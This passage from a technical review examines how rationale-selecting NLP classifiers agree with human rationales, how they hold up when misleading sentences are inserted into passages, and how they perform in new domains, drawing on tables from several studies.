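| Bottleneck, Hotel | 23.5 → 22.6 | 94.0 → 59.3 |

Agreement fell in every case, but the smallest drops came with the largest losses in performance. The F1 of 99.5 on SQuAD is hardly possible, because the selector keeps 70 per cent of the sentences and only one sentence is the reference evidence. The figure is probably recall, which an extra distracting sentence would not directly lower.

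The hotel result is easier to interpret. When the added sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the selector picked the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. The beer selector picked "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5 per cent of the time. On average, the hotel selector picked only 18.4 per cent of the inserted tokens, but that is roughly one word in a sentence of four or five, and one word was enough to flip many predictions. A person would also mark "dirty" in a real complaint about a room, but the selector had learned to treat such words as evidence regardless of what they describe.

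Agreement with human rationales can also drop without a drop in accuracy. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, inserted short sequences of words designed to change a model's selection but not its prediction. Existing models tended to select more meaningless tokens while still giving the same answers. Both using a stronger encoder such as BERT and training on human rationales made the selections more susceptible to the attack.

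### Training the selector on human rationales

Training the bottleneck selector on human rationales improved its agreement with them, but also made it select the inserted sentence more often. On MultiRC, agreement on unaltered text rose from 15.8 to 36.1, while the rate of selecting the inserted sentence rose from 35.8 to 58.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues broke down the FEVER results by what the selector chose when the inserted sentence came first.

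| Selected sentences | Share, unsupervised | Accuracy | Share, supervised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
| Evidence and inserted sentence | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
| Inserted sentence only | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | 0% | 68.0 |

Supervision raised the share of passages in which the selector found the evidence from 66 to 88 per cent, but it also raised the share in which the selector chose the inserted sentence from 56 to 88 per cent. Both models were most accurate when they selected the evidence and avoided the inserted sentence, and supervision helped only with finding the evidence. It had taught the selector to recognise sentences that resemble a claim, and the inserted sentence was designed to resemble the claim.

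Chen and colleagues report that supervision didn't improve robustness, because the supervised bottleneck model's scores fell more than the unsupervised version's on all three tasks that have human rationales. But the supervised model had also started higher, and after the insertion the two versions differed by only 1.2 points on FEVER, 0.1 on MultiRC and nothing on SQuAD. So supervision improved performance on ordinary text, and the insertion cancelled the improvement.

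The selector needed examples of what to reject, so the researchers inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised it for choosing them. The supervised selector still found the FEVER evidence in about 89 per cent of passages, but it now chose the misleading test sentence in about 30 per cent instead of 88. Accuracy after the insertion rose from 81.4 to 86.1. The gain came from excluding more irrelevant text, while the rate of finding human-marked evidence hardly changed.

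*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2022) reports improvements in classification, rationale extraction and resistance to attacks, and infers that robustness and better explanations are connected. But the model's training included adversarial changes to the input, which could have made it resistant even without the explanations.

### Learning to select from entailment

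In *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) trained the selector on labels from an entailment model rather than directly on human rationales. They fine-tuned the entailment model on 10 per cent of the human rationales, then used it to compare each sentence with the claim. A sentence counts as evidence if it entails a claim whose correct label is "supported" or contradicts one whose correct label is "refuted". Neutral sentences don't count.

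The researchers measured agreement on unaltered text, then added a misleading sentence before each passage. The losses in the table are percentages of the original F1, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | FEVER: agreement | F1 lost | Inserted sentence selected | MultiRC: agreement | F1 lost | Inserted sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | – | 11.2% | – | – | 29.6% | – |
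| Selector trained on human rationales | 83.4 | 10.8% | 54.6% | 64.1 | 14.3% | 68.3% |
| Bottleneck with 25% of the rationales | 38.4 | 12.0% | 100% | 52.7 | 4.9% | 93.0% |
| Entailment signal | 80.1 | 7.8% | 32.3% | 56.4 | 10.2% | 67.2% |

On FEVER, the model with the entailment signal looks robust on every measure. Its agreement fell by only 8.4 per cent under the insertion, compared with 37 per cent for the selector trained on human rationales. That selector had slightly higher agreement on unaltered text but lost more F1, so anyone choosing between the two by their original agreement scores would have picked the less robust model. The bottleneck model had less than half that selector's agreement and lost only a little more F1.

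The MultiRC results are harder to explain because the bottleneck model had the lowest agreement and nearly always selected the inserted sentence, yet lost the least F1. Its classifier must often have ignored the sentence. A mask can exclude misleading text, but a classifier can also learn to handle misleading text that the mask selects, and agreement measures only the selection.

The entailment model added knowledge from its earlier training on several inference datasets, and checking whether a sentence supports a claim is close to the FEVER task. Yeo and colleagues therefore show that better selection can improve both agreement and robustness, but not that the higher agreement made the model more robust.

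### From inserted text to new domains

If a selection matches the human rationale exactly on the altered text, the inserted words can't reach the classifier and the prediction stays the same. Agreement on altered text is therefore directly linked to robustness against insertions, at least when agreement is nearly perfect. Agreement doesn't guarantee robustness in a new domain, because a grocery review contains no inserted sentence to remove, and its evidence may be words, such as "delicious", that a classifier trained on instrument reviews has rarely seen.

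Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two select-then-predict models on 12 changes of domain, with five runs each. HardKuma trains its selector and classifier together, using LSTMs. FRESH trains an ordinary BERT on the full text, ranks the tokens with a saliency method, and trains a second BERT on the top-ranked tokens alone.

HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from a full-text LSTM's in 9 of the 12 cases. Six of these are shifts between kinds of Amazon product, where the scores differ by at most 1.6 points. The result for the shift from SST to IMDB is less reassuring, because HardKuma scored 65.7 against the LSTM's 71.9 and the gap isn't significant only because HardKuma's standard deviation was 15.1. The shift from IMDB to Yelp is also less reassuring. HardKuma scored 47.2 against the LSTM's 41.0, and both are below the score of about 50 that random guessing between two equally common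 labels would give.

FRESH matched full-text BERT in 5 of the 12 cases when it used the better saliency methods. The best method overall was scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. When trained on 20 per cent of the words in the SST texts, FRESH with scaled attention scored 88.1 on Yelp, compared with 87.9 for the full-text model. When trained on Yelp and tested on SST, it scored 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model.

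Excluding models trained on Yelp, full-text BERT lost an average of 5.9 points when the domain changed, and FRESH with scaled attention lost 5.6. Removing most of the text did little harm in these cases, but it barely reduced the loss from changing domains. The large advantage that selectors had on beer reviews with an inserted sentence did not appear when the domain changed. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure agreement, resistance to inserted text and accuracy in new domains on the same select-then-predict models.

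### Stable rankings and accuracy in a new domain

One might expect a robust model to rank words in a new domain much as a model trained in that domain would. To test this, Chrysostomou and Aletras applied the same saliency method to both models on the same texts and correlated the rankings. They also measured how many top-ranked words the models shared. The table shows the overlap in the top 20 per cent of words in instrument reviews between a BERT trained on grocery reviews and one trained on instrument reviews. The F1 scores are for FRESH trained on grocery reviews.

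| Saliency method | Overlap | F1 on groceries (ID) | F1 on instruments (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.51 | 67.3 | 63.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.30 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 62.6 | 58.0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.72 | 48.6 | 40.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 48.7 | 40.3 |
| Random scores | 0.21 | – | – |

The saliency methods with the most stable rankings produced the worst classifiers. With DeepLIFT, the two models' selections overlapped little more than expected by chance, yet FRESH scored 63.6 on instruments, close to the full-text model's 64.5. Correlations over whole texts were also low for DeepLIFT and consistently high for the two gradient methods.

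Chrysostomou and Aletras interpret low correlation as a sign that the model relies less on spurious correlations from its training data. A simpler explanation fits their figures at least as well. The two gradient methods also gave the worst F1 on groceries, so they were probably selecting poor words in both domains. A method that responds weakly to what a model has learned will rank words similarly for any two models. The comparison therefore shows that a stable ranking isn't good evidence of robustness, but because it is between saliency methods, it can't show that a model with less stable rankings is more robust.

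The study used no human rationales, but its overlap figures limit how closely the selectors could have agreed with them on average. If people had marked as many words as each selector chose, two selections that shared 30 per cent of their words could average a token F1 of at most 0.65 against those marks. Both selections could still contain good evidence. In the review "Work great and sound good", models trained on music-related products gave more weight to "sound good" and the grocery model gave more weight to "Work great", though either phrase is enough to identify the review as positive.
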